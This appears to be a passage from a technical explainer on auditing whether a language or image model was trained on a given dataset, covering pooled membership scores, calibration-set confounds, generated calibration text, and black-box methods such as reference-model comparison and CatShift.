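Discarding extreme scores before the t-test pushes the false positive rate back up, because the remaining scores vary less than the full set. If the auditor discards 5% of each set separately and the scores follow a bell curve, t is about 12% too large, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% has an actual rate of 1.9%. Shuffling the labels and repeating the discarding in each shuffle corrects this.

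### How many passages the auditor needs

Suppose part B contains 1,000 query passages and 1,000 calibration passages, and the average scores of the two sets differ by 0.1 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045 standard deviations. Dividing 0.1 by this gives a t of about 2.2 and a one-sided p-value of 0.013. For classifying individual passages, the same difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, and the best threshold would classify only 52% correctly.

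With 100 passages per set, t would typically be 0.7, which is not evidence. With 5,000, it would be 5. The number of passages needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so with slightly better scores, far fewer are needed. The table below shows how many B passages each set needs for an 80% chance of detection with a false positive rate of 1%, if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

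| AUC for one passage | Difference in standard deviations | Passages needed in each set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 16,000 |
| 0.53 | 0.11 | 1,800 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 640 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 160 |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 46 |

Maini and colleagues found that about 100 passages were enough for more than half of the Pile subsets, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. By this calculation, 100 passages are enough only if the combined score has an AUC of at least about 0.62.

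Puerto and colleagues found that pooling often gains less than the calculation suggests. They audited the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and measured how well their pooled score separated training text from unseen text at each scale:

| Pile subset | AUC for one paragraph | AUC for one document | AUC for 500 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
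| Hacker News (forum threads) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

GitHub had no signal to pool. But a single paragraph from a court opinion gave an AUC of 0.53, so pooling 500 independent opinions should have given an AUC above 0.9, even if only one paragraph from each was used. A few extreme scores may have dominated the averages. Replacing the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test raised the AUC for court opinions to 0.59 and slightly improved the results on eight of ten subsets.

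The Hacker News result also had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five random seeds, so it depended heavily on which documents the researchers drew. Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling works only when the AUC for one paragraph is above 0.51.

Auditing requires much less text for fine-tuning, where developers use smaller datasets and often make several passes over them. Puerto and colleagues trained a Pythia model for four more passes on Wikipedia articles. The AUC for a paragraph rose only to 0.58, but for 500 articles it was 0.997. For Phi-2, a small language model fine-tuned to answer questions with written-out reasoning, the AUC was 0.79 for one question and 0.99 for a set of 20.

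### Do newer scores help?

Researchers have proposed many new scores since 2024, but on carefully matched data they do not beat the older ones. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words, not the model's outputs, could not tell the two groups apart.

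The zlib ratio, from 2021, had the highest average AUC of any method that needs no labeled examples, at 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, and its later refinement, Min-K%++, averaged only 0.56. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that repeatedly refines its own membership scores, but acknowledges that it fails when members and non-members have nearly identical distributions. The method's AUC was 0.57 on the matched data of Shi and colleagues.

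The kind of text mattered more than the choice of score. These are the AUCs for single passages, averaged over the more effective methods and the four model sizes:

| Training text | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| School mathematics problems with written-out reasoning | 0.90 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.88 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

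An auditor might need only a handful of the mathematics problems, but would have almost no signal to pool from the academic papers. Yet scientific papers were among the easiest texts to detect in Puerto and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, so success on one model doesn't reliably predict success on another. The average AUC of the more effective methods rose with model size, from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but gained only another 0.01 at 32 billion.

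Shi and colleagues also tested methods that learn from labeled members and non-members. The best had an AUC of 0.68, no higher than the zlib ratio's. When it learned from eight kinds of text and was tested on a ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61. An auditor therefore can't count on weights learned from other text with known membership.

This is an argument for choosing one score in advance and dropping part A. An auditor with 2,000 passages per set could then test all of them instead of reserving half for the regression. Halving the test passages divides t by √2, so a fitted combination must separate the sets 1.4 times as far to reach the same t. On OLMo 2's pre-training text, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.59, and a fitted combination would need about 0.63 to match it. Choosing the score in advance also fixes its direction, so the direction can't be reversed to fit the data. The risk is choosing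 a score that doesn't work on the text being audited. Maini and colleagues found that every score they tried failed on at least some parts of the Pile.

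## Choosing, checking or generating the calibration set

Whichever score the auditor chooses, the calibration data must be unseen by the model and come from the same distribution as the query dataset. As the example of the sharper scans showed, a difference in distribution between the two sets can lead to a false accusation. It can also hide real use. Real use can also be hidden if the model was trained on the calibration data, because both sets then score like training data.

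Meeting both requirements is hard because the surest way to find text a model has never seen is to take text written after its training ended, and newer text also covers newer topics.

### The Wikipedia confound

WikiMIA, a popular test collection for membership scores, consists of passages from Wikipedia articles about events. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 or later, so researchers use it on language models trained in between. Maini and colleagues ran Min-K%, the loss on a passage's least likely tokens, on WikiMIA and on two other pairs of sets, using Pythia models:

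| Treated as members | Treated as non-members | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old articles the model trained on | New articles | About 0.7 |
| Old articles the model trained on | Unseen articles from the same period | About 0.5 |
| Old articles the model never trained on | New articles | About 0.7 |

The model in the last row had trained on neither set, yet Min-K% separated them as well as it had separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members, because the score reflected the age of the articles.

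Pooling makes this confound worse. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.7 means that the mean scores of the two sets differ by about 0.74 standard deviations. An audit with 100 passages in each set would typically give a p-value of about one in ten million, even though the developer never used the articles.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) classified WikiMIA passages as members or non-members without a language model, using only the latest date mentioned in each passage. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, this identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership method. A classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

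Researchers kept using collections of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested their method on a new collection of older and newer patents in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, which won a best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The method adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is in other text. Maini and Suri (2025) repeated the Wikipedia comparisons with this method in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024’s Best Paper*. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the method separated training articles from unseen articles of the same period with an AUC of 0.542, against 0.526 for plain loss. It separated an old set from a new one with an AUC of 0.667, although the model had seen neither. The two other models they tested showed the same pattern.

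Image collections have the same problem. VL-MIA/Flickr, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, takes its members from COCO, a public image collection, and its non-members from other photographs on Flickr. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, trained a simple classifier on features such as local edges and textures, without access to the model under audit. On one version of the benchmark it reached an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.740 for the best published membership method. *AutoMIA* (2026) still uses the benchmark and describes the shift between the two sources as making it harder, although such a shift makes high scores easier to get.

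### Sources of calibration data

If the calibration data are harder for the model than the query data for reasons other than training, the query data look familiar by comparison, which biases the audit toward "used". The bias is toward "not used" if the calibration data are easier or the developer trained on some of them.

| Source | Likely difference | Verdict this favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned drafts | Rougher writing | "Used" |
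| Earlier versions of published text | Sentences shared with the published version | "Not used" |
| Later work by the same author | New names, events and subjects | "Used" |
| A benchmark's test split | Copies in the training data | "Not used" |
| Another hospital's scans | Different scanners and patients | "Used" if its scans are harder to classify, "not used" if they are easier |

#### Unpublished drafts

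Maini and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts of a published book chapter as the calibration set. But a model trained on the published chapter was also trained on every sentence the drafts share with that chapter. An abandoned book avoids this overlap, though its author may have abandoned it because it was worse than the published one.

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the query and calibration sets are random samples of the same author's writing. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They used some of the remaining posts as the query dataset and others as the calibration set. The model had trained on neither, but the test indicated that it had trained on the query posts. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and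 below 0.001 with 10 to 25.

Zhao and colleagues put this down to differences in subject from post to post. But they had divided the posts at random, so the two groups of posts came from the same process. A likelier fault is that the test treated passages from one post as independent evidence, which is the same mistake as counting 20 scans of one patient as 20 patients. Shuffling whole posts between the groups should give a valid p-value. (All five results also come from the same blogger, so they don't show how often such an error happens.)

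#### Later work by the same author

New work can safely be assumed to be absent from the model's training data, but its dates and fashions distinguish it from older work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a word-counting classifier, without using a language model, on several collections that divide members from non-members by date.

| Collection | AUC of the word classifier | Some of the most telling words |
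| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA, short passages | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Scientific papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 0.60 | training, github |

Matching the sets on publication date may not be enough. In one collection of out-of-copyright books, members and non-members had similar original publication dates, from 1850 to 1910. The word classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg, which hosts the books, had changed the standard notices it adds to each file. After the first and last tenth of every book were removed, the classifier's AUC was still 0.89.

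Comparing papers from a narrow window around the training data cutoff works better. Meeus and colleagues compared papers from the last month of a model's training data with papers from the following month, and the word classifier's AUC fell to 0.53. The membership methods also fell to nearly chance, though one had scored 0.68 on papers from a longer period.

Even texts written a month apart can differ in ways that reveal their dates. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a formatting term for a conference with a March deadline. The auditor also has to know when the training data end, which can be long before the model's release. The audit needs enough text from both before and after that date, which a newspaper can supply but a novelist can't.

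#### A benchmark's test split

A test split that its makers chose at random and kept secret is nearly ideal. The Pile's makers set aside validation and test text at random, and the word classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the collection, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But unseen text can contain copies of training text. Meeus and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia articles also occur in its training data. For code from GitHub, the figure is 76.9%. If the test split is public, the developer may have trained on all of it.

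Test data gathered later by imitating the original procedure may not match the original data. To build LAION-MI, a collection for auditing image generators, researchers needed unseen counterparts to images with English captions. They took images with captions in other languages, translated the captions into English, and kept a subset that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the originals. Emelyanov and colleagues could not tell the two sets of images apart better than chance. However, Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of the members by looking for rare words in the captions, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-members. The best membership method had identified 2.5%. The captions matched on average but differed in their unusual cases, to which a t-test is sensitive.

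#### Another hospital's scans

A change of scanner would also alter the edges and textures that distinguished the Flickr photographs, so a classifier could probably tell two hospitals' scans apart. That alone doesn't show which way the audit will err. A newer scanner at the departed hospital can lead to a false accusation, as in the earlier example, but a newer one at the other hospital can make the audit miss real use. Patients who visited both the other hospital and a consortium member also make a "not used" verdict more likely, because the target may have trained on scans of the same people.

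#### Calibration data from the accuser

The writer who accuses a developer is often the only person with drafts suitable for calibration, and she can bias the audit by choosing which ones to hand over. Zhao and colleagues warn that a writer could deliberately supply mismatched text.

An author can cause a false positive by leaving out a small share of her draft passages. Suppose the losses on the drafts follow a bell curve, and the drafts are otherwise just like her published books. If she omits the 10% with the lowest loss under the target model, the average loss on the rest rises by about 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 passages on each side, the p-value is then typically about one in a million, even if the developer never used her books. She can choose which passages to omit without access to the target, because text with a low loss under one language model usually has a low loss under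 others.

The arbiter can reduce this risk by asking for everything the author wrote in a given period, checking the dates against backups, and drawing the calibration set at random. An author can do better by setting text aside at random before publication. The drafts must also stay private, since a developer who obtains them could train the next model on them and spoil any later audit.

### Checking the set before the audit

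The auditor should settle on a calibration set before seeing the target's scores on the query dataset. Otherwise, someone could keep changing the set until the verdict suits one side. Four checks help, starting with the easiest.

#### Remove duplicates

A calibration passage that also appears in the query dataset cannot serve as unseen data, because a developer who used the query dataset has trained on that passage too. Copies outside the query dataset also matter. Meeus and colleagues point out that well-known quotations from a book may be all over the internet, so a model can learn them without training on the book.

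Removing too much creates a new problem. The makers of MIMIR, a filtered version of the Pile's training and test text, removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, using a mild rule for one version and a strict rule for another. The mild rule removes a passage if over 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data, and the strict rule removes it if over 20% of its seven-word sequences do. The word classifier of Meeus and colleagues then had these AUCs:

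| Part of the Pile | No filtering | Mild rule | Strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Medical papers | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Most code resembles other code, so the files left after filtering are mostly unusual. An auditor can avoid creating such a difference between the query and calibration sets by filtering them the same way, removing both items when a query item and a calibration item overlap heavily.

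#### Train a classifier that never sees the model

The auditor next trains a classifier to tell query items from calibration items by their content alone, and tests it on held-out items. Meeus and colleagues trained on 80% of the documents and tested on the other 20%. All passages from one book, or all scans of one patient, should be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

An AUC well above 0.5 means the sets differ systematically. The audit can still be right, because the difference may not affect the membership scores. If the published books are about sailing and the drafts are about farming, a word classifier will separate them easily, but a language model may predict both equally well.

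An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't rule out a difference between the sets large enough to mislead the audit. With 200 independent test items from each set, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so an AUC of 0.53 is consistent with guessing. As the earlier calculation implies, an equally small difference in membership scores is enough for a false accusation when the audit pools 1,000 passages per set. Simple classifiers can also miss differences in grammar and style. The audit still gave the wrong result for a group of the blogger's posts that a small neural network could tell apart from the rest only 52% of the time.

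#### Run the audit on two unseen sets

The auditor can directly test whether a difference between the query and calibration sets leads to a verdict of "used" by replacing the query dataset with other unseen data and running the whole audit on the target model.

The unseen data that replaces the query dataset has to differ from the calibration set in the same way as the query dataset does. Comparing two random halves of one set can reveal only faults in the statistics. For the departed hospital, the auditor could take unseen scans from ten other hospitals and treat each hospital's scans in turn as the query dataset. If three of the ten come out as "used", the calibration set is unfit. Suppose instead that a journalist's articles from 2021 are in dispute, the calibration set contains articles from 2024, and the model's training ended in 2022. The auditor could compare articles from 2023 and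 2026, which are also three years apart and which the model has not seen.

*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to images by rearranging two existing benchmarks into two new collections, one with only images that were in the training data and one with only images that were not. A membership method that separates the two halves of either collection must be responding to the kind of image rather than to membership.

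#### Run the audit on an older model

The auditor can also keep both sets as they are and change the model. A model whose training ended before the query dataset was published cannot have trained on it. If the audit also returns "used" for this model, the cause must be a difference between the sets or a fault in the test.

Suppose the target's average loss is 2.90 on the published books and 3.00 on the drafts, a gap of 0.10. If the older model's losses are 3.20 and 3.29, then 0.09 of the gap existed before anyone could have trained on the books. The auditor can subtract the older model's loss from the target's loss on each passage and test whether the difference is lower for the books than for the drafts.

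The subtraction is only approximate, because a better model may handle rough drafts more easily, or gain more on polished prose, without having been trained on either. Testing several older models of different ability would show how much the gap varies. The check works best when the dispute is about fine-tuning, because the same model before fine-tuning can serve as the older model. Zhao and colleagues used only posts published after the Pile was released, so the original Pythia model could not have been trained on them. Auditing that model would have shown whether the posts themselves caused the false accusation.

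### Writing the calibration set with a generator

Many authors have no unpublished work that would pass these checks. Zhao and colleagues therefore generate the calibration text, as follows:

1. Cut the author's documents into sequences of 32 or 64 tokens, shuffle them, and split them into two parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on one part. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.
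3. Cut each sequence in the other part in half. Give the generator the first half and let it write a new ending. The real endings become the query dataset and the new endings the calibration set.
4. Train a small classifier to tell real endings from generated ones by the text alone. Train another that also receives the target's membership scores.
5. On fresh pairs of endings, use a t-test to check whether the classifier with membership scores separates real from generated text better than the text-only classifier does. If it does, return a verdict of "used".

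The last two steps are needed because generated text always differs slightly from the original. Suppose the text-only classifier gives a generated ending a 0.55 probability of being generated and the real ending 0.47, a difference of 0.08. If the classifier with membership scores gives 0.58 and 0.44, its difference is 0.14, and the pair contributes an excess of 0.06. The null hypothesis is that the average excess is zero or less.

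The quality of the generator matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the author's text, but a neural classifier could tell the real text from the generated text with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With the new endings, the AUC was 0.52. Short sequences help because the generator has less opportunity to depart from the author's style, and the real and generated endings continue the same sentence.

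Zhao and colleagues also force the weight of every membership score in the classifier to be positive. Generated text tends to be simpler than human text, so the target model may have a lower loss on it. Without the constraint, the regression could then treat high loss as a sign of membership, the reversal described earlier for published books and drafts.

#### Results

The method gave the right answer for both sets of the blogger's posts. For the posts used in fine-tuning, adding membership scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556, with a p-value of 0.01. For unseen posts, it raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.539, with a p-value of 0.13.

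They then tested 16 parts of the Pile on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated endings for the final test. At a threshold of 0.05, all 32 verdicts were correct. The p-values were at most 0.04 for the training text and at least 0.06 for the unseen text. Four verdicts on two parts of the training data of OLMo, another open model, were also correct.

The paper's text puts all the p-values for unseen data above 0.1, but its results include four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used for dataset inference, these four would have been false accusations. For two larger Pythia models, the p-value for unseen court opinions was 0.05. The researchers also discarded a different share of outliers for each model size, from 1% to 20%, and an auditor would have to set this share without knowing whether the model was trained on the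 data.

Changing different parts of the method causes opposite errors. Without the comparison between the two classifiers, the method labeled both training text and unseen text as "used". With GPT-4's paraphrases as the calibration set, it labeled both as "not used", because the paraphrases were so easy to recognize that membership scores did not help.

The weak point is the assumption that any improvement over the text-only classifier comes from membership. A large language model's loss also depends on style, which programs use to detect machine-written text. The text-only classifier is a small network trained on about 2,000 examples, so the target's scores may reflect differences in the text that the classifier missed. This could explain why membership scores raised the AUC by 0.02 or more on unseen court opinions, European Parliament proceedings and Stack Exchange posts. An auditor can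 check for this effect by running the same procedure on an older model.

The method also needs plenty of text, because the generator and both classifiers are trained on it. A writer with several books has enough, but the method has failed on datasets the size of typical benchmarks.

### Auditing for data the auditor may not hold

Generating a calibration set does not help when possessing the data is illegal. Developers and law enforcement agencies want to know whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse, but auditors may not collect such images, even for safety work. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) simulate this case by training an image classifier on ordinary photographs and letting the auditor use every class of image except the one being tested. In a real audit, an agency with lawful access would run the finished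 test on the few abuse images it holds.

Calibration models fail when they were not trained on an image's class. They give that class almost zero confidence, so any confidence the target model shows in it looks like evidence that the target trained on the image, whether or not it did.

Thaker and colleagues instead use quantile regression, which needs only one extra model, and that model doesn't have to imitate the target. The auditor runs the target on unseen images of permitted kinds and scores each image by the gap between the target's two highest outputs. The auditor then trains the extra model to predict, from an image, the score that only 1% of similar unseen images would exceed. If the actual score of an image in question is above its predicted threshold, the auditor counts it as a member of the training set.

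The model learns this threshold by minimizing the pinball loss. For a score s and a predicted threshold ŝ, the loss is 0.99(s − ŝ) when the score is above the threshold and 0.01(ŝ − s) when it is below. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the loss on the images above it and increases the loss on those below. The two effects balance when exactly 1% of the scores are above. (In the image experiments, the researchers predicted a mean and a spread for each image and worked out the threshold from those, because the pinball loss is hard to minimize directly.)

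On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted here into 20 broad classes, the method identified 3.8% of the members of a class missing from the auditor's data while wrongly flagging 1% of the class's non-members. An approach based on 16 calibration models identified 1.4%. On ImageNet, the rate for missing classes stayed at about 3.8% when the auditor lacked from 100 to 900 of the 1,000 classes. The method also helps an auditor who has every class but very few images. With ten images per ImageNet class, it identified 3.9% of members, compared with 9.0% with all the available images.

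These rates are low for single images, and the researchers did not test whole datasets. But an auditor can pool the flags from many images. If unseen images pass the threshold 1% of the time and members pass 3.8% of the time, an agency with 190 independent images could conclude that the dataset was used when at least five pass. This rule would wrongly accuse a developer about 4% of the time and detect real use about 85% of the time.

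That calculation depends on the 1% rate holding for images the auditor has never examined. The extra model reduces each image to a list of features. Thaker and colleagues prove that the rate holds if, for any combination of features and score, the ratio of its frequency in the new kind of image to its frequency in the old is a linear function of those features. They could measure the rate directly in their experiments because they had unseen images of the missing class, which a real auditor lacks. If the true rate were 3% instead of 1%, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least five of 190 unseen images would pass, leading the auditor to accuse a developer who had used none of them.

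## Auditing a model that returns only text

A calibration set doesn't help an auditor who has no scores to compare. The scores for language models described above require the probability of each token in the auditor's own passage, and commercial interfaces rarely provide it. Some return probabilities only for text the model writes, as a developer says of OpenAI's chat interface in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. Another developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

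### What hidden probabilities cost the auditor

In the earlier passage of five tokens, the least likely token had a probability of 0.02. Suppose that training on the passage raises this to 0.03. The average loss then falls by 0.08, which a pooled test could detect. The visible text stays the same because another word is still more likely there.

The auditor could estimate a token's probability by asking for the next token many times and counting how often the right one appears. But for a single token, it takes about 1,400 answers to tell a probability of 3% from one of 2% four times out of five, with a 5% false positive rate.

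*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) needs fewer answers because it gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. It estimates each word's probability three times: with the passage alone, after texts known to be unseen, and after known training texts. On commercial models it used ten samples per estimate, so a 32-word passage needs 960 answers. An audit with 1,000 such passages each from the dataset and the calibration set would need nearly two million.

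On passages from WikiMIA-25, a successor to WikiMIA, the method identified an average of 42% of members across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members. If WikiMIA-25, like WikiMIA, separates members from non-members by date, the method may partly be detecting the age of the articles.

Rough probability estimates can be enough if the auditor pools a huge number of them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, and its test only needs to rank the probabilities roughly correctly. With at most 16 samples per prefix, the test got p-values below 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it used three million prefixes, which meant collecting up to 48 million answers.

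Two methods published in 2025 do not need probabilities. One compares the target model's answers with those of other models, and the other compares them with the target's answers after further training.

### Comparing the target with reference models

Zhou and colleagues first used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-Turbo for three passes on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions and answers that Databricks published after the cutoff date of the model's original training data. They asked the model Dolly's questions before and after fine-tuning, and counted the answers that nearly reproduced Dolly's.

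They measured closeness with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and combines the similarities into one number. A close paraphrase therefore scores almost as high as a copy. These are the numbers of answers with a BERTScore above 0.95:

| Type of question | Questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
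| Classification | 2,136 | 168 | 869 |
| Open questions | 3,742 | 54 | 180 |
| Finding information in a passage | 1,506 | 263 | 290 |
| Questions about a given passage | 1,773 | 135 | 151 |

Four fifths of the increase came from the classification questions. When the passage already contained the answer, the model reproduced that answer about as often without training on it. Some of the classification increase may also come from the model learning how Dolly formats such answers, which it could have learned from other classification questions.

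An auditor of a finished model sees only one of the last two columns, and a count of 263 means little without the other. Reference models provide an estimate of both. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Choose several open models that never trained on the query dataset, for example because their developers released them before it existed. Zhou and colleagues used five, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.
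2. Fine-tune a copy of each on the query dataset.
3. Put the dataset's questions to all these models. Keep a question only if every fine-tuned copy comes closer to the dataset's answer than its original does, by a BERTScore margin of more than 0.3.
4. Put the remaining questions to the target, three times each.
5. Compare the target's answer with those of each original and its fine-tuned copy. Count the question as positive if the answer is closer to the copy's by more than 0.3 for all five pairs, using the most favorable of the three attempts. Otherwise count it as negative.
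6. Return a verdict of "used" if positive questions outnumber negative ones.

Let Sᵢ be the similarity between the target's answer and original model i's answer, and let Sᵢᵗ be the similarity between the target's answer and the answer from model i's fine-tuned copy. A question is positive if Sᵢᵗ − Sᵢ > 0.3 for every i. Suppose there are five pairs of models. In four of them, the target's answer scores 0.85 against the copy and 0.50 against the original, but in the fifth it scores 0.80 and 0.55. The fifth margin is 0.25, so the question is negative. If 38 of 60 questions are positive, the verdict is "used".

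Without step 3, the method classified the data as "not used" for all 80 models that had trained on it. Training on the data hardly changes a model's answers to most questions, so those questions almost always count as negative.

In the experiments, the two groups of reference models differed in more than whether they had been trained on the query dataset. The originals were chat models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The copies started from the corresponding base models and learned to answer questions by training on the query dataset. Step 3 may therefore also select questions on which the dataset's style differs from an ordinary chatbot's.

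#### Accuracy on unrelated and similar data

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four public instruction datasets, Dolly, Alpaca, SlimOrca and OpenHermes 2.5. For each, they audited 20 models trained on it and 20 that were not. All 160 verdicts were correct. But the models not trained on the dataset had been trained on other data, so the method could have succeeded by recognizing the dataset's general style.

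They therefore ran a harder test with identically distributed data. They split each dataset at random, removed near-duplicates between the halves, trained models on one half and audited them for use of the other. The method wrongly flagged 5 of 80 outside models, two on SlimOrca and three on OpenHermes. It made no mistakes on 20 further models that had the same design as the reference models.

Adding more reference models, with two further designs, corrected three of the five errors. But a question must then satisfy more conditions to be kept, and with 14 pairs, fewer than 50 questions often remained. The stricter rule also makes real use harder to detect, an effect this experiment could not measure because it included only honest models.

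#### When the developer used only half

When Zhou and colleagues trained 40 models, each on 75% of a dataset, the method missed two. At 50%, it missed some models on all four datasets, including three of the ten for SlimOrca and three of the ten for OpenHermes. They did not test smaller shares, arguing that membership inference on single items suits those cases better.

This limit comes from the majority rule. Suppose a developer trained on a fraction q of the questions, and a share a of those test positive, as does a share b of the rest. The overall share of positives is then qa + (1 − q)b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, it exceeds one half only when q does. More questions make the estimate of this share more precise but don't raise the share itself, so this method can't detect a smaller q with more data, as a pooled test of loss can.

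The same formula suggests that the method partly detects style. If training had affected only the questions the developer used, b would be zero, and a model trained on half of the questions would almost never reach a majority. The method detected most such models, so some untrained questions almost certainly counted as positive.

The majority rule also has no stated false positive rate, and the 6% in the split-dataset test applies only to the models and datasets used there. An auditor with enough other models that never trained on the dataset could rank the target's share of positives among those models' shares, much like the rank test with calibration models.

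#### Fine-tuning data and other models' answers

Every test of the method used models fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs. In pretraining, each text has far less influence, so the fine-tuned copies would greatly exaggerate the effect of the query dataset. A novel also isn't made up of question-and-answer pairs. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply when a writer suspects that a developer pretrained a model on her books.

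Alpaca and SlimOrca contain answers written by OpenAI's GPT models, which could also cause false accusations. The honest models in the first test included some trained on other GPT-written collections, and the method cleared all of them. But Zhou and colleagues did not audit the GPT models that wrote the answers. Those models would probably give answers similar to the ones in the datasets even without having trained on them. A model trained on their answers to similar questions might too, as in the five errors on split datasets.

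### Training the target again

In CatShift, the method of Xiong and colleagues, the auditor fine-tunes the target itself:

1. Split the query dataset into two parts. Cut every document in half, so that the first half serves as a prompt and the second as its continuation.
2. Give the target the prompts from one part and from a calibration set, and save its continuations.
3. Fine-tune the target on the other part of the query dataset. Xiong and colleagues used 600 passages.
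4. Give the fine-tuned model the same prompts. Measure how similar each new continuation is to the old one, for example with BERTScore. A lower similarity means a larger shift.
5. Compare the two lists of similarities with a KS or Mann-Whitney test. Return a verdict of "used" if the query continuations shifted significantly more, with a p-value below 0.1.

The method is based on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. By the end of pretraining, a model that was trained on the query dataset has partly forgotten it because of the text that came later. Training the model again on part of the dataset quickly restores what it had learned from the rest, so its continuations of documents that the auditor held back also change. A model that never saw the dataset has to learn it from scratch, so its continuations should change less.

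Further training might instead change a model's answers less on its training data, because its errors there are already smaller. In Xiong and colleagues' approximation, the change in the output is proportional to the model's error multiplied by the square of its sensitivity to changes in the parameters. They argue that the model is much more sensitive on training data, but the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the case for CatShift rests on experiments.

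The auditor should also make the test one-sided, which the KS test in the paper is not.

#### Results on pretraining data

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues tested pretraining data. They audited the training and validation text of 22 parts of the Pile, using the validation text as the unseen baseline. The AUC for distinguishing used datasets from unused ones was 0.979 on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and between 0.941 and 1.000 on three other models with up to 20 billion parameters.

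On the Pythia model, the method flagged 15 of the 22 training sets as used and none of the validation sets. The AUC looks better than this detection rate because a more lenient cut-off would have found more training sets without many more errors. An auditor with one dataset and no known answers can't choose that cut-off afterwards. On the other three models, the method wrongly flagged two validation sets in total.

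Xiong and colleagues found that scientific papers were the hardest training data to detect on the Pythia model. They report the most false positives on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and suggest that the regular style of long literary works makes unseen books look like training data. This would make audits of novels less reliable.

CatShift did much better than the method in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates hidden probabilities from how similar the generated words are in meaning to the true words. That method had an AUC of 0.465 on the same Pythia model, no better than guessing. However, Xiong and colleagues chose the fine-tuned version of each open model by its loss on both sets, which an auditor who sees only text may not have.

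They also audited GPT-3.5 with BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts. The p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in the training data and 0.711 for unseen books. This is weak evidence because the unseen books are newer. If the baseline consisted of newer books in both tests, the age difference alone could produce both p-values.

#### Why the calibration set still has to match

Both sets of continuations come from the same fine-tuned model. If the two sets are identically distributed and the developer used neither, fine-tuning on further query documents should affect both equally. Training on similar data then causes no bias. Results on the validation text show this, since the models had trained on other text from the same sources.

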